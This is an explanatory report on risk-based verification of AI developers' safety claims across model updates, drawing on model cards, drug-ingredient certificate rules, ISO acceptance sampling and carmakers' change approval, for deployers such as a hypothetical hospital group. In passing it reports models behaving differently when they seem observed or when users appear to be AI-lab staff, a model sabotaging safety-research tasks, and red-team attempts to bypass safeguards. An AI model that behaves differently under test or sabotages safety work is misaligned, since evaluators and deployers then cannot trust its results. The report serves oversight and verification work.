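# Risk-Based Verification of AI Developers' Safety Claims Across Model Updates

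## What AI developers claim about safety and why others re-test it

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a document with each new model that describes how they tested it, what it can do and where it misbehaved. The document may be called a model card, which describes the model, or a system card, which also covers the safeguards the developer puts around it, though companies use the two names loosely. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now publishes cards of more than 200 pages. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) call both kinds "model reports" and give two reasons for publishing them: the results are evidence for the developer's safety claims, and outsiders can examine the methods behind them.

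A safety claim is a statement in a card that a model behaves safely, lacks a dangerous ability or has adequate protection. Hospitals, banks, software firms and governments rely on these claims, mostly without having seen the tests. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own product or service. A re-test is a check of a developer's claim by someone other than the developer. Deployers have to decide which claims to re-test, how thoroughly and how often, and how much weight to give earlier results after the model changes.

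### Three kinds of claim in one card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers one model under two names. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for vetted organisations and has looser safeguards.

Some of its claims are measured rates. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and measured the share of replies that did not help with the harm. That share was 94.67% (± 0.73 points) over the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, and 99.53% (± 0.08) on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Anyone with a set of harmful requests and a way to grade the replies can attempt a similar measurement.

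A finding that a dangerous ability is absent is harder to check. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of a threshold it calls CB-2, the ability to replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. It had ratings from expert panels, a 16-hour exercise with biologists and several automated design tasks, and it based its conclusion on weaknesses it saw in the model's originality, strategic judgement and sense of its own accuracy. Failed tests can mislead. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran an earlier Anthropic model through a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, which the model did not finish. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the exercise.

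Developers also make overall judgements. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". Its argument for this rating draws on many tests, monitoring of its own staff's use and its safeguards. A re-tester can examine that argument but cannot reproduce the rating by repeating a single test.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI (HAI) advises policymakers to ask what exactly a developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The test for the rate of harmless replies measures almost exactly what is claimed, but the testing behind the CB-2 finding is much less direct, and it is not obvious what evidence would be sufficient. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card for the next version, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model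 remains below CB-2 but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have put it above.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. People use a system built on the model. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* lists the usual parts of such a system: a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), documents that the software retrieves for the model, tools the model can operate, and filters on inputs and outputs. A model's name alone therefore does not identify which system was tested.

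The two rates of harmless replies differ because Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai with a near-final version of the site's system prompt, and over the API with none. The same weights failed 0.47% of the time with the prompt and 5.33% without it, or about eleven times as often. In longer staged conversations about child safety, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 100% of cases on claude.ai and 84% over the API. Both sets of figures leave out the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds in production, so neither describes exactly what a customer gets.

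A hypothetical hospital group runs an assistant for patient messages on a model that the developer hosts. The group writes its own system prompt, lets the assistant look up records and adds its own filter. Neither 94.67% nor 99.53% measures that assistant. The hospital and the developer may also define harm differently. Over the API, Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below Anthropic's previous release, and most of that gap came from requests about illegal drugs. The model typically refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details, such as how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted many such replies as failures, but a hospital might want some of them.

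An update is any change to the model or the system that can alter behaviour, such as new weights, a reworded system prompt, a retuned filter, a new tool, or a different rule for deciding which model answers. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with a rule that passed some queries to a different model. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name that the developer can point at a newer version. If the hospital's software calls an alias, the developer can switch it to a different model without the hospital changing any code. If it calls a snapshot, the weights should stay the same, but the developer can still change the filters around them, sometimes without telling anyone.

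Scores in a single card can also come from different versions of a model. Anthropic ran most of its September tests on the final snapshot, but it took several of the biological scores from an earlier version without harmlessness safeguards, because refusals would have made the final model look less capable than it is. This is a sensible way to test for a dangerous ability, but it means that not all the scores in the card are directly comparable.

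### What deployers and regulators can do about a claim

A deployer chooses a model and configures how it is used. The hospital group can switch to another model, stay on an old snapshot, tighten its prompt, have a nurse review drafts before they reach patients, or stop the assistant from answering medication questions. It cannot inspect the weights, and it cannot demand the developer's test records unless its contract provides for it.

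A regulator can order a developer to act, and it can publish its own findings. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users worldwide, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research centre Simula. AISI tests models itself and publishes the results. Having these powers does not give a regulator expertise, however. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that privacy and consumer-protection agencies probably lack the knowledge of AI to investigate misleading disclosures about training data. Safety claims seem unlikely to be easier for them to investigate.

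### How many claims an outsider can verify

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury collected 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and checked whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. Chaudhury scored each claim on a custom six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21%, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mostly because of ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the test procedure, or lack of access to the developer's test setting.

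Two readers could interpret Anthropic's "low" risk differently. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun a comparison in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, because the tasks are internal to the company. OpenAI reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as a sibling model, Sol, in a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks, but "half as many" does not show how many flags there were.

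The way a test is run can hide a real difference between models. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both its model o3 and the older o1, using a format with one correct answer per question. The test's makers later recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick out every correct answer. When they ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format in its card but had not explained that it might conceal an improvement, so a reader of the card alone would have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1.

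Chaudhury conducted the audit alone, using one rubric, and calls it a proof of concept. The claims concern performance and reliability as well as safety. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of everything developers publish, the 95% confidence interval around 21% would run from about 13% to 33%. Chaudhury examined what developers released and did not re-run their tests, so a claim that outsiders cannot verify may still be true.

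Other audits reached similar conclusions. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from 68 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project, and found 38.1% well supported. Safety claims had the lowest share, at 26.3%. These percentages are not directly comparable with Chaudhury's because the documents and the scale differ. Reed and colleagues compared three cards from spring 2025, among the most detailed of their time, with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Seven of its criteria went unmet in all three. None of the cards gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or a concrete result that would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

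### The case for taking the developer's word, and the case against

Developers know their models better than anyone and can test them in ways that customers cannot. For the September card, Anthropic tested a version of the model without its safeguards, compared the model with 57 human specialists on a biological design problem, and monitored its use inside the company. It also hired outside testers, including Trajectory Labs, which spent roughly 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. A hospital group could reproduce only a small fraction of this work. Developers are also legally required not to mislead their customers, and the cards do include unfavorable results. Anthropic reported that the new model handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than its recent predecessors, and that its own estimate of misalignment risk had increased.

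Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) observe in *Don't Trust the Process* that competition tempts companies to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that restricted access, which companies justify by trade secrets, privacy and security, makes this easier to get away with. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also found setbacks reported beneath a reassuring headline. AISI's testers had measured Mythos 5 as about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and Anthropic published that result but did not give it prominence. Simula saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation and rated Anthropic as more forthcoming than its rivals on some points. These problems look more like slanted emphasis than invented numbers, and a deployer can correct for some of them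 by reading past the summary.

Paying independent auditors does not settle whether developers' safety claims are true. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions persist about the science and the evaluators' independence. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to staff above all, but that auditors who work alongside staff soon find it hard to criticise them. Another difficulty Krywko describes is that models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be, as the research group Transluce found. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work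 at an AI laboratory.

The best reason for a deployer to re-test is that even an honest, accurate figure for claude.ai describes how claude.ai behaves. Only a test of the hospital's own assistant, with its own prompt and the kinds of message the hospital's patients send, can show how that assistant behaves.

### Too many updates to test, and results that expire

Anthropic made at least seven releases in the 165 days from May 28 to November 9, 2026, or about one every four weeks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 came out on May 28, followed by cards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their replacements on November 9. Claude Opus 5.5 also came out between September 1 and November 9; the card for Mythos 5.2 compares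 the new model with it in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Repeating Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of work for seven releases would take 518 hours, about thirteen working weeks, and would cover only the claims about cybersecurity safeguards. A deployer can skip releases, but not indefinitely, and its own prompts and tools change in between.

Testing only once is cheaper, but the result can become outdated. In the September card, Anthropic also gives figures for Fable 5, the June model, on the same test of harmful requests. The failure rate over the API rose from 3.06% for Fable 5 to 5.33% for Fable 5.1, an increase of about three quarters in under three months. On claude.ai, the rate was nearly unchanged, going from 0.46% to 0.47%. A customer who tested Fable 5 through the bare API in June and then switched to Fable 5.1 without re-testing would have greatly underestimated the failure rate, although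 a June result from claude.ai would still have been close.

A developer's risk assessment can change even when the model stays the same. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic described Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk. By September it had raised its assessment to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Cards can also change after publication. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic revised its description of one set of safeguards and corrected a risk rating from "low" to "very low". A deployer that records a claim without the date of the card may therefore be unable to tell later which wording it relied on.

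Drug manufacturers have the same problem with each delivery of ingredients, and they test less when the supplier has a good record.

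## How other industries let suppliers earn lighter testing

Drug factories buy ingredients in lots, and a lot usually arrives with a certificate of analysis, the supplier's own report of its test results. Regulators in the United States and Europe let a factory rely partly on the certificate instead of repeating every test on every lot, under fairly specific conditions.

### Accepting a supplier's certificate

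The American rule, 21 CFR 211.84, dates from 1978. Its current text, eCFR's *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*, requires a manufacturer to keep each lot out of use until its quality control unit releases it. The manufacturer must normally also test each ingredient against all the written specifications for purity, strength and quality. Paragraph (d)(2) lets the manufacturer accept the supplier's report of analysis instead, but it must still run at least one specific identity test to confirm that the material is the substance named on the label. It must also establish that the supplier's analyses are reliable, by validating the results "at appropriate intervals".

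The rule doesn't specify how long those intervals should be. Under paragraph (b), the supplier's past quality history is also one of the criteria for deciding how many containers to open for sampling. The requirements are lighter for bottles and caps than for ingredients. A manufacturer can accept them on the supplier's certificate after a visual check, subject to the same periodic validation. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Questions and Answers Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* adds that staff can do the visual check entirely in the warehouse once the supplier has proved reliable.

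The validation in paragraph (d)(2) checks the supplier's laboratory more than its product. A supplier with an honest and competent laboratory can still make a bad lot, but its certificate will show the bad result and the factory can reject the lot. According to eCFR, the US rule for dietary supplements requires the buyer to first qualify the supplier by confirming its results, and requires the certificate to give the test methods, the limits and the actual results. The three model cards that Reed and colleagues audited would probably not have met that standard, since none stated a concrete result that would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

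The European conditions are more detailed. The European Commission's *Chapter 5* (2014), the production chapter of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, also requires an identity test on every batch. Before a manufacturer reduces its own testing, it should have experience with the supplier, including having assessed its earlier batches and compliance history. The manufacturer should audit the sites that do the testing, and a qualified person at the supplier should sign each certificate. The manufacturer should also run a full analysis at intervals based on risk and compare the results with the certificate. If they disagree, it should investigate and stop accepting the supplier's certificates until it has fixed the problem.

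Under Chapter 5, the manufacturer should also consider "any significant change in the manufacturing or testing processes", so a supplier's switch to a new test method is relevant even if its factory stays the same. The manufacturer should pay attention to transport and storage too, so that the test results "remain applicable to the delivered material".

Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, describes a method called rotational testing. For each delivery from a qualified supplier, the manufacturer performs all the critical tests and one non-critical test, taking the non-critical tests in turn. If there were six non-critical tests, the manufacturer would perform each one on every sixth delivery. A supplier loses its qualified status if the manufacturer rejects any of its material because of a quality problem.

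### The glycerin poisonings

Glycerin is a harmless syrup that manufacturers use in liquid medicines. Diethylene glycol is a cheaper industrial solvent that looks and tastes similar but destroys the kidneys. In Haiti in 1995 and 1996, at least 80 children died after taking paracetamol syrup made with glycerin that contained diethylene glycol.

It happened again in Panama in 2006, with cough syrup from a government laboratory. Bogdanich and Hooker traced the shipment for *The New York Times* in "From China to Panama, a Trail of Poisoned Medicine" (2007). Forty-six barrels labelled as 99.5% pure glycerin had passed through three trading companies on three continents, and none had tested the contents. Repeated alterations to the certificate had removed the names of the manufacturer and the previous owner. When the article appeared, families had reported 365 deaths and investigators had confirmed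 100.

In May 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance noting that in such outbreaks the drug makers had not run full identity tests on the glycerin. They had relied instead on the certificate of analysis, which was often a copy on a distributor's letterhead and did not make clear where the glycerin came from. The FDA recommended that manufacturers test every lot of glycerin for diethylene glycol, with a limit of 0.1%. In 2009 the US Pharmacopeia, which sets official standards for drug ingredients, made this test part of the identity tests for glycerin. Under paragraph (d)(2) a certificate can replace a purity test but not the identity test, so American manufacturers could no longer leave this check to the supplier.

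The poisonings continued despite this response. In January 2023 the World Health Organization counted more than 300 deaths, mostly of children under five, from contaminated syrups in the Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan. That May the FDA extended its guidance to propylene glycol and other high-risk ingredients.

In Panama the certificate was false, but a true certificate for real glycerin would also have been useless if it had accompanied the wrong barrels. Periodic validation of the original laboratory would not have caught the substitution, since a swap can happen in any shipment. Catching it required testing the delivered barrels with a method that could tell glycerin from the likely substitute. A deployer that relies on a model card runs a similar risk when the model answering its requests is not the one the developer tested.

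### Lots, samples and the switching score

The drug rules leave the manufacturer to decide how much to test. Acceptance sampling, which factories use for items such as screws and capacitors, provides numerical rules. *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), the final draft of the current International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard, defines a lot as a definite amount of a product, material or service "constituted under essentially the same conditions". The inspector counts the faulty items in a sample from the lot and accepts the lot if the count is no higher than the acceptance number. The buyer also sets an acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst average fault rate it will tolerate over a series of lots.

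IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for business software that applies the standard, gives an example in which the AQL is 0.65%, the sample is 125 items and the acceptance number is 2. The inspector finds one faulty item and accepts the lot.

A single such test gives a buyer limited protection. By the binomial formula, a lot with 0.65% faulty items passes about 95% of the time, but a lot with 2% faulty items, three times the limit, still passes about 54% of the time. Most of the protection comes from rules that make inspection stricter or lighter as results accumulate. The table gives these switching rules as IFS states them.

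| Current inspection | Event | Next inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 rejections within 5 or fewer consecutive lots | Tightened |
| Normal | Switching score of at least 30, steady production, and approval by the responsible authority | Reduced |
| Tightened | 5 consecutive acceptances | Normal |
| Tightened | 5 rejections while on tightened inspection | Discontinued |
| Reduced | 1 rejection, irregular production, or another good reason | Normal |
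| Discontinued | Better quality, and approval by the responsible authority | Tightened |

IFS uses the 1999 edition of the standard, ISO 2859-1. The third edition came out in January 2026. The main changes listed in ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) concern skip-lot sampling and the statistical curves for each plan, and do not include changes to these thresholds.

Under the example's sampling plan, a supplier whose lots are 2% faulty has about a 75% chance of moving to tightened inspection within its first five lots, compared with about 2% for a supplier exactly at the 0.65% limit. Tightened inspection uses a stricter acceptance criterion. If the inspector kept the sample of 125 but lowered the acceptance number from 2 to 1, a lot with 2% faulty items would pass about 28% of the time instead of 54%. FAO's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling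 Plans*, which applies the same rules to visible defects in fruit, notes that only the first inspection of each lot counts. A supplier therefore cannot repair its record by sorting a rejected lot and resubmitting it.

Reduced inspection takes longer to earn. It requires a switching score of 30, and the score starts at zero. When the acceptance number is 2 or more, a lot adds 3 points only if it would also have passed with the AQL one step stricter. In the example, the stricter AQL lowers the acceptance number to 1, so a lot with at most one faulty item adds 3 points. A lot with two faulty items passes but resets the score to zero. Reaching 30 under this rule takes at least ten lots in a row. When the acceptance number is 0 or 1, every accepted lot adds 2 points and a rejection resets the score, so reaching 30 takes at least fifteen lots in a row.

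Because a narrow pass resets the score, suppliers that barely meet the limit rarely get reduced inspection. A supplier with a fault rate exactly at the 0.65% limit has about an 11% chance of scoring 3 points on all of its first ten lots, compared with about 93% for a supplier with a fault rate of 0.1%.

Reduced inspection uses a smaller sample, so it is worse at distinguishing good lots from bad ones. For example, with a sample of 50 items and an acceptance number of 1, a lot with 2% faulty items would pass about 74% of the time. The buyer accepts the weaker test because it also has the results from earlier lots. Those results are evidence about the next lot only if the same process makes it under the same conditions. If a factory stops for two months and restarts with different staff or worn tools, ten good lots from before the stoppage are much weaker evidence. This is presumably why irregular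 production ends reduced inspection even when no lot has failed.

### Skipping whole lots

Under skip-lot sampling, the buyer accepts some lots without inspecting them. The version in the 2025 draft requires good results from the ten preceding lots, after which the buyer inspects an average of two lots in five. The buyer chooses those lots at random, so the supplier cannot take extra care over only the lots that will be inspected. This saves a lot of inspection work but greatly reduces the buyer's protection. If the buyer kept the plan from the example, it would reject a lot with 2% faulty items only about 18% of the time, because it would inspect 40% of such lots and reject 46% of those.

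ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005) sets demanding conditions for skip-lot sampling, in which buyers inspect only some lots. The supplier needs a documented system for controlling quality and design changes, and must not have gone through any change that might harm quality. The product must have a stable design and no critical class of fault. Unless the parties agree otherwise, production must have been essentially continuous for six months, with at least one lot a month, and quality must have stayed within the acceptance quality limit (AQL) throughout that time. Buyers also need reason to believe that the lots they skip are as good as the lots they inspect.

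The product must also reach a qualification score of 50 within 20 lots. With an acceptance number of 2, a lot adds 5 points if its sample has no faulty items and 3 points if it has one. Any other result resets the score. Ten lots in a row with clean samples are enough. According to IFS, after a failure the buyer goes back to inspecting every lot. To requalify, the supplier must have at least four lots in a row accepted and reach a score of 18 within six lots. Otherwise, the product loses skip-lot status.

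### When a carmaker's supplier changes something

Carmakers have a separate procedure for changes. The Automotive Industry Action Group, an association of carmakers and their suppliers, sets it out in its manual *Production Part Approval Process* (fourth edition, 2006). Before a supplier ships a new part in volume, it sends the customer evidence that its real production line can make the part to specification. The full file has 18 elements, including design records, a process control plan, measurements of finished parts, material test results and a signed warrant. The sample parts must come from a significant production run, normally one to eight hours of work and at least 300 consecutive parts, using the production tools at the production site.

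Approval covers that part, made by that process at that site. If the supplier plans to change any of these, it must notify the customer and normally has to submit the part for approval again. The changes it must report include a new material, new or modified tools, a move to another plant, a different subcontractor for work such as heat treatment, a new inspection method, and restarting tools that have stood idle for a year or more. The customer can waive a new submission or ask for a short one, but the supplier cannot decide on its own that a change is too small to report.

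AI developers' tests do not always meet the condition about production tools. For example, some of the biological scores in Anthropic's September card come from an earlier version of the model. A hospital group makes the same compromise, with less justification, if it tests its assistant in a developer's web console without its own prompt, record lookups and filter.

### How far the rules fit AI

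The sampling rules work because lots from one steady process resemble each other. ISO limits its 2026 standard to a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and a buyer with several processes has to apply the standard to each separately. A new model has new weights and can behave quite differently from its predecessor, as Fable 5.1 did over the API, so it is closer to a redesigned part than to another lot of the same part. New models also come too slowly to build up a switching score. The Fable line had three releases between June and November 2026, and at that pace ten would take nearly two years.

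The industrial rules, however, withdraw lighter testing after a change. The European guide tells manufacturers to consider significant changes before relying on a supplier's results, ISO's skip-lot conditions exclude suppliers that have gone through a harmful change, and carmakers can demand a whole new approval. A hospital group that followed these rules would treat September's model as a changed part instead of carrying over June's test results unchecked. It would ask the developer what had changed, test again, and reduce its testing only once it had new results.

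The hospital can apply some of its experience with the developer's reports to a new model. The American drug rule is about whether a supplier's analyses are reliable, and a developer's test team, methods and candour may stay much the same while its models change. If the hospital had re-tested eight of a developer's claims across three models and all eight had held, it would have some reason to believe the ninth, even about a new model. Fable 5's results were a poor guide to Fable 5.1's over the API, but Anthropic reported the higher failure rate in the new card, so a customer who read and trusted the company's figures would have known about it. The European condition about testing processes is also relevant, because a developer's earlier record is weaker evidence if it changes its test questions, its grading or the system prompt it tests with.

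A deployer that stays on one snapshot has something close to a steady series of lots. If the hospital also keeps its prompt, tools and filter fixed, each month's replies to patients come from roughly the same conditions, and ISO's definition of a lot includes services. Staff could draw a random sample of each month's replies, count the faulty ones and compare the count with an acceptance number. The months are not fully comparable, because patients ask different things in flu season and the developer may retune its own filters without notice. The hospital would therefore need to confirm that it was still using the same model before adding each month to the series.

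Skipping the test of a new model is harder to defend than skipping a monthly check on an unchanged one. ISO designed its sampling scheme to limit the risk of accepting an occasional poor lot. A factory that accepts a poor lot uses it up and moves on to better ones, so its average quality stays tolerable. A hospital usually runs one model at a time, so a poor model would handle every message until somebody noticed or the next update arrived.

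AI claims are also harder to check. Glycerin has an official specification and a standard test, so two competent laboratories should agree about a barrel. Outsiders could directly verify only about a fifth of the AI claims in Chaudhury's audit. Unlike glycerin, a model can also respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. Manufacturers can design products to pass tests, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software. A long record of good scores on a test the developer knows in advance should therefore reduce later testing less than the same record on private questions drawn from the deployer's own use.

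Notification is the part of the car industry's system that most deployers would struggle to copy. A carmaker can require suppliers by contract to report changes, and refuse parts from any that don't. A hospital group that buys access to a model on standard terms has much less bargaining power. It can ask for notice of changes and call a snapshot instead of an alias, but it will still have to look for unannounced changes itself.

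Skip-lot sampling excludes critical faults, and that rule applies to AI models almost unchanged. The 2005 standard also rules out skipping when the AQL is below 0.025%, or one faulty item in 4,000, however good the supplier's record is. For the hospital's assistant, advice to take a dangerous dose of a medicine would be a critical fault, so the hospital should keep testing for it after any number of good months. It could safely check less often whether replies are too long or use too much jargon.

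## Choosing which claims to check, how deeply and by whom

A card of more than 200 pages contains far more claims than a hospital group could test, and most of them have little to do with patient messages. The group could sensibly start with a register of claims, a table listing the claims it relies on and what it knows about each.

### Building the register

Each entry should record the developer's exact wording, the version of the model and system that the claim covers, the evidence behind it, the harm if the claim is false, who relies on it, and how easily an outsider could check it.

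Exact wording matters because a paraphrase can change the claim. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with that number, but a paraphrase such as "well under double" would have been wrong.

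The entry should also give the document's date. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, one dated February 11 and a revision it received on March 3.

Broad claims are easier to check in pieces. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its case that misalignment risk is low into eight claims. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment across all kinds of situations, unnoticed by Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Its four supporting sub-claims are weaker, with two using "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger claim, but only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine several sub-claims at once, and Anthropic lists this kind of awareness among the report's limitations.

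Some entries in the register will contain no claim. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR argues that developers' statements about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra is writing about catastrophic risk, but a hospital will find similar gaps. If the card does not mention children's doses, the register should have a row for them that reads "no claim".

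The table shows three entries from the hospital group's register. The developer's claims are invented.

| | Dosing advice | Hidden instructions | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | The model gives dangerous dosing advice in under 1% of risky requests | The model resists instructions hidden in messages | Catastrophic risk is low |
| Version covered | Final snapshot, no system prompt | Earlier snapshot, developer's own software | All the developer's models at a stated date |
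| Evidence | A rate and a description of the test, without the questions | A short summary, with no rate | A long argument, partly redacted |
| Harm if false | A patient takes a dangerous dose | The assistant discloses part of a patient's record | Mass harm, far beyond the hospital |
| Who relies on it | Patients, who get the replies directly | Patients and the hospital's privacy office | Governments and the public; the hospital only when it chooses a supplier |
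| Ease of checking | Easy, with a pharmacist to grade replies | Moderate, with skill in attacking such systems | Very hard without confidential access |

The developer tested dosing advice without the hospital's prompt, record lookups or filter. The hospital should therefore write its own version of the claim beside the original, stating that its assistant, as patients use it, gives dangerous dosing advice in response to under 1% of risky requests. It should do the same for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides commands in text that the assistant will read.

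### Ranking the claims

A simple rule is to score each claim from 1 to 3 on harm, reliance and doubt, and multiply the scores.

- **Harm** is 1 for a nuisance, 2 for serious damage that people can recover from, and 3 for death or worse.
- **Reliance** is 1 if the deployer would do much the same whether or not the claim were true, or if another safeguard would nearly always prevent the harm. It is 2 if other safeguards would prevent some of the harm, and 3 if there is nothing else.
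- **Doubt** is 1 if an outsider has confirmed the claim on a similar system, 2 if the developer gives a result and a method but for a different set-up, and 3 if there is no measurable result or outsiders cannot see the evidence.

| Claim | Harm | Reliance | Doubt | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing advice | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Hidden instructions | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Catastrophic risk | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

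Hidden instructions score 2 for reliance because the hospital's filter would stop some leaks. The catastrophic-risk claim comes last for the hospital, which would use the assistant in much the same way if the risk were somewhat higher. A government deciding whether to restrict the model depends on that claim completely, so it would score the claim 3 for reliance, and the claim's priority would be 27, the highest possible.

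Multiplying the scores gives a crude estimate of expected loss, because they represent how bad the harm would be, how likely the claim is to be false, and how likely it is that nothing else would prevent the harm. A catastrophe's severity score is only one and a half times that of a leaked record, although a catastrophe is far worse than that. Changing one score by a point can also produce a tie for first place. For instance, if nurses approved every reply before it went out, reliance on the dosing claim would fall to 2 and its priority to 12, the same as for hidden instructions. The hospital should record its reasons next to the scores and treat close results as ties.

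The formula omits ease of checking because including it would lead the hospital to test whatever was convenient, such as tone and reading level. The hospital should first decide what matters, then use ease of checking to choose a method and a tester. One exception to the ranking is worth recording in advance. If a false claim could lead the deployer's own product to kill or seriously injure someone, the deployer should test that claim itself, whatever the score.

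### Four depths of checking

An outsider can read the developer's method, repeat the test, test the same claim by another method, or review the whole argument with access to confidential evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three functions of outside assessment. Confirmatory assessment checks the developer's own work by reading the method, repeating the test or reviewing the argument. Robustness assessment uses methods the assessor chooses, including deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards. Supplementation is less a way of checking claims than of adding outside expertise or staff to the developer's own testing. The Forum's members are the companies under assessment, and its report describes their practices without setting a standard. The distinction between confirmatory and robustness assessment is still useful, because the two catch different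 mistakes.

Reading the developer's test method takes the least effort. A hospital pharmacist could find out in an afternoon what the developer counted as dangerous, whether the requests resembled real patients' messages, and whether a person or another model graded the replies. Reading the method can expose flaws in the test's design but not mistakes in carrying it out, so a bug in the grading software would probably go unnoticed.

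Replication can catch the bug. It requires a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and the Forum admits these are often hard to get. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so a small difference between two results does not mean the claim is false. Assessors seldom repeat everything and more often choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. By that standard, if a developer claimed a rate under 1%, a measured rate of 0.9% would deserve replication more than one of 0.1%.

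A replication can also reproduce a misleading result. For example, anyone who repeated OpenAI's virology test in its original format would presumably also have missed the difference between o3 and o1.

For the hospital, testing by another method means writing new requests based on what its own patients ask and sending them to the complete assistant. This comes closest to what the hospital needs to know, but a result that differs from the developer's is harder to interpret. If the hospital measured 3% and the developer had claimed under 1%, the claim might be false, the hospital's requests might be harder, or its system prompt might be making the model worse. Sending the same requests to the model without the hospital's prompt, tools and filter would help separate these explanations. If the rate fell to 1%, the hospital would know to look at its own set-up first.

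Reviewing the whole argument is the only one of the four that suits a judgement such as "catastrophic risk is low". Reviewers look for unstated assumptions, selective evidence, circular reasoning, and places where the developer treats a failure to find danger as proof of safety. The Forum notes that safeguards may not work in practice as the documents describe, and that reviewers who do no testing of their own will miss some ways to bypass them.

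### What an audit can assure

"Independently audited" can mean that auditors looked quickly at a company's documents or that they spent months working inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the higher levels, they depend less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

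AAL-1 matches best practice in early 2026, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. The paper proposes AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible when the paper was published in January 2026. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, so no current audit can give a deployer that guarantee.

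Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing because they assess AI companies. But the paper's scale also shows the limits of audits. It covers only audits with access to non-public information, so it does not apply to the hospital's own test of dosing advice. Even an AAL-4 audit of the developer would not show whether the hospital's system prompt leads the assistant to give bad advice.

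### METR's review of a "low" rating

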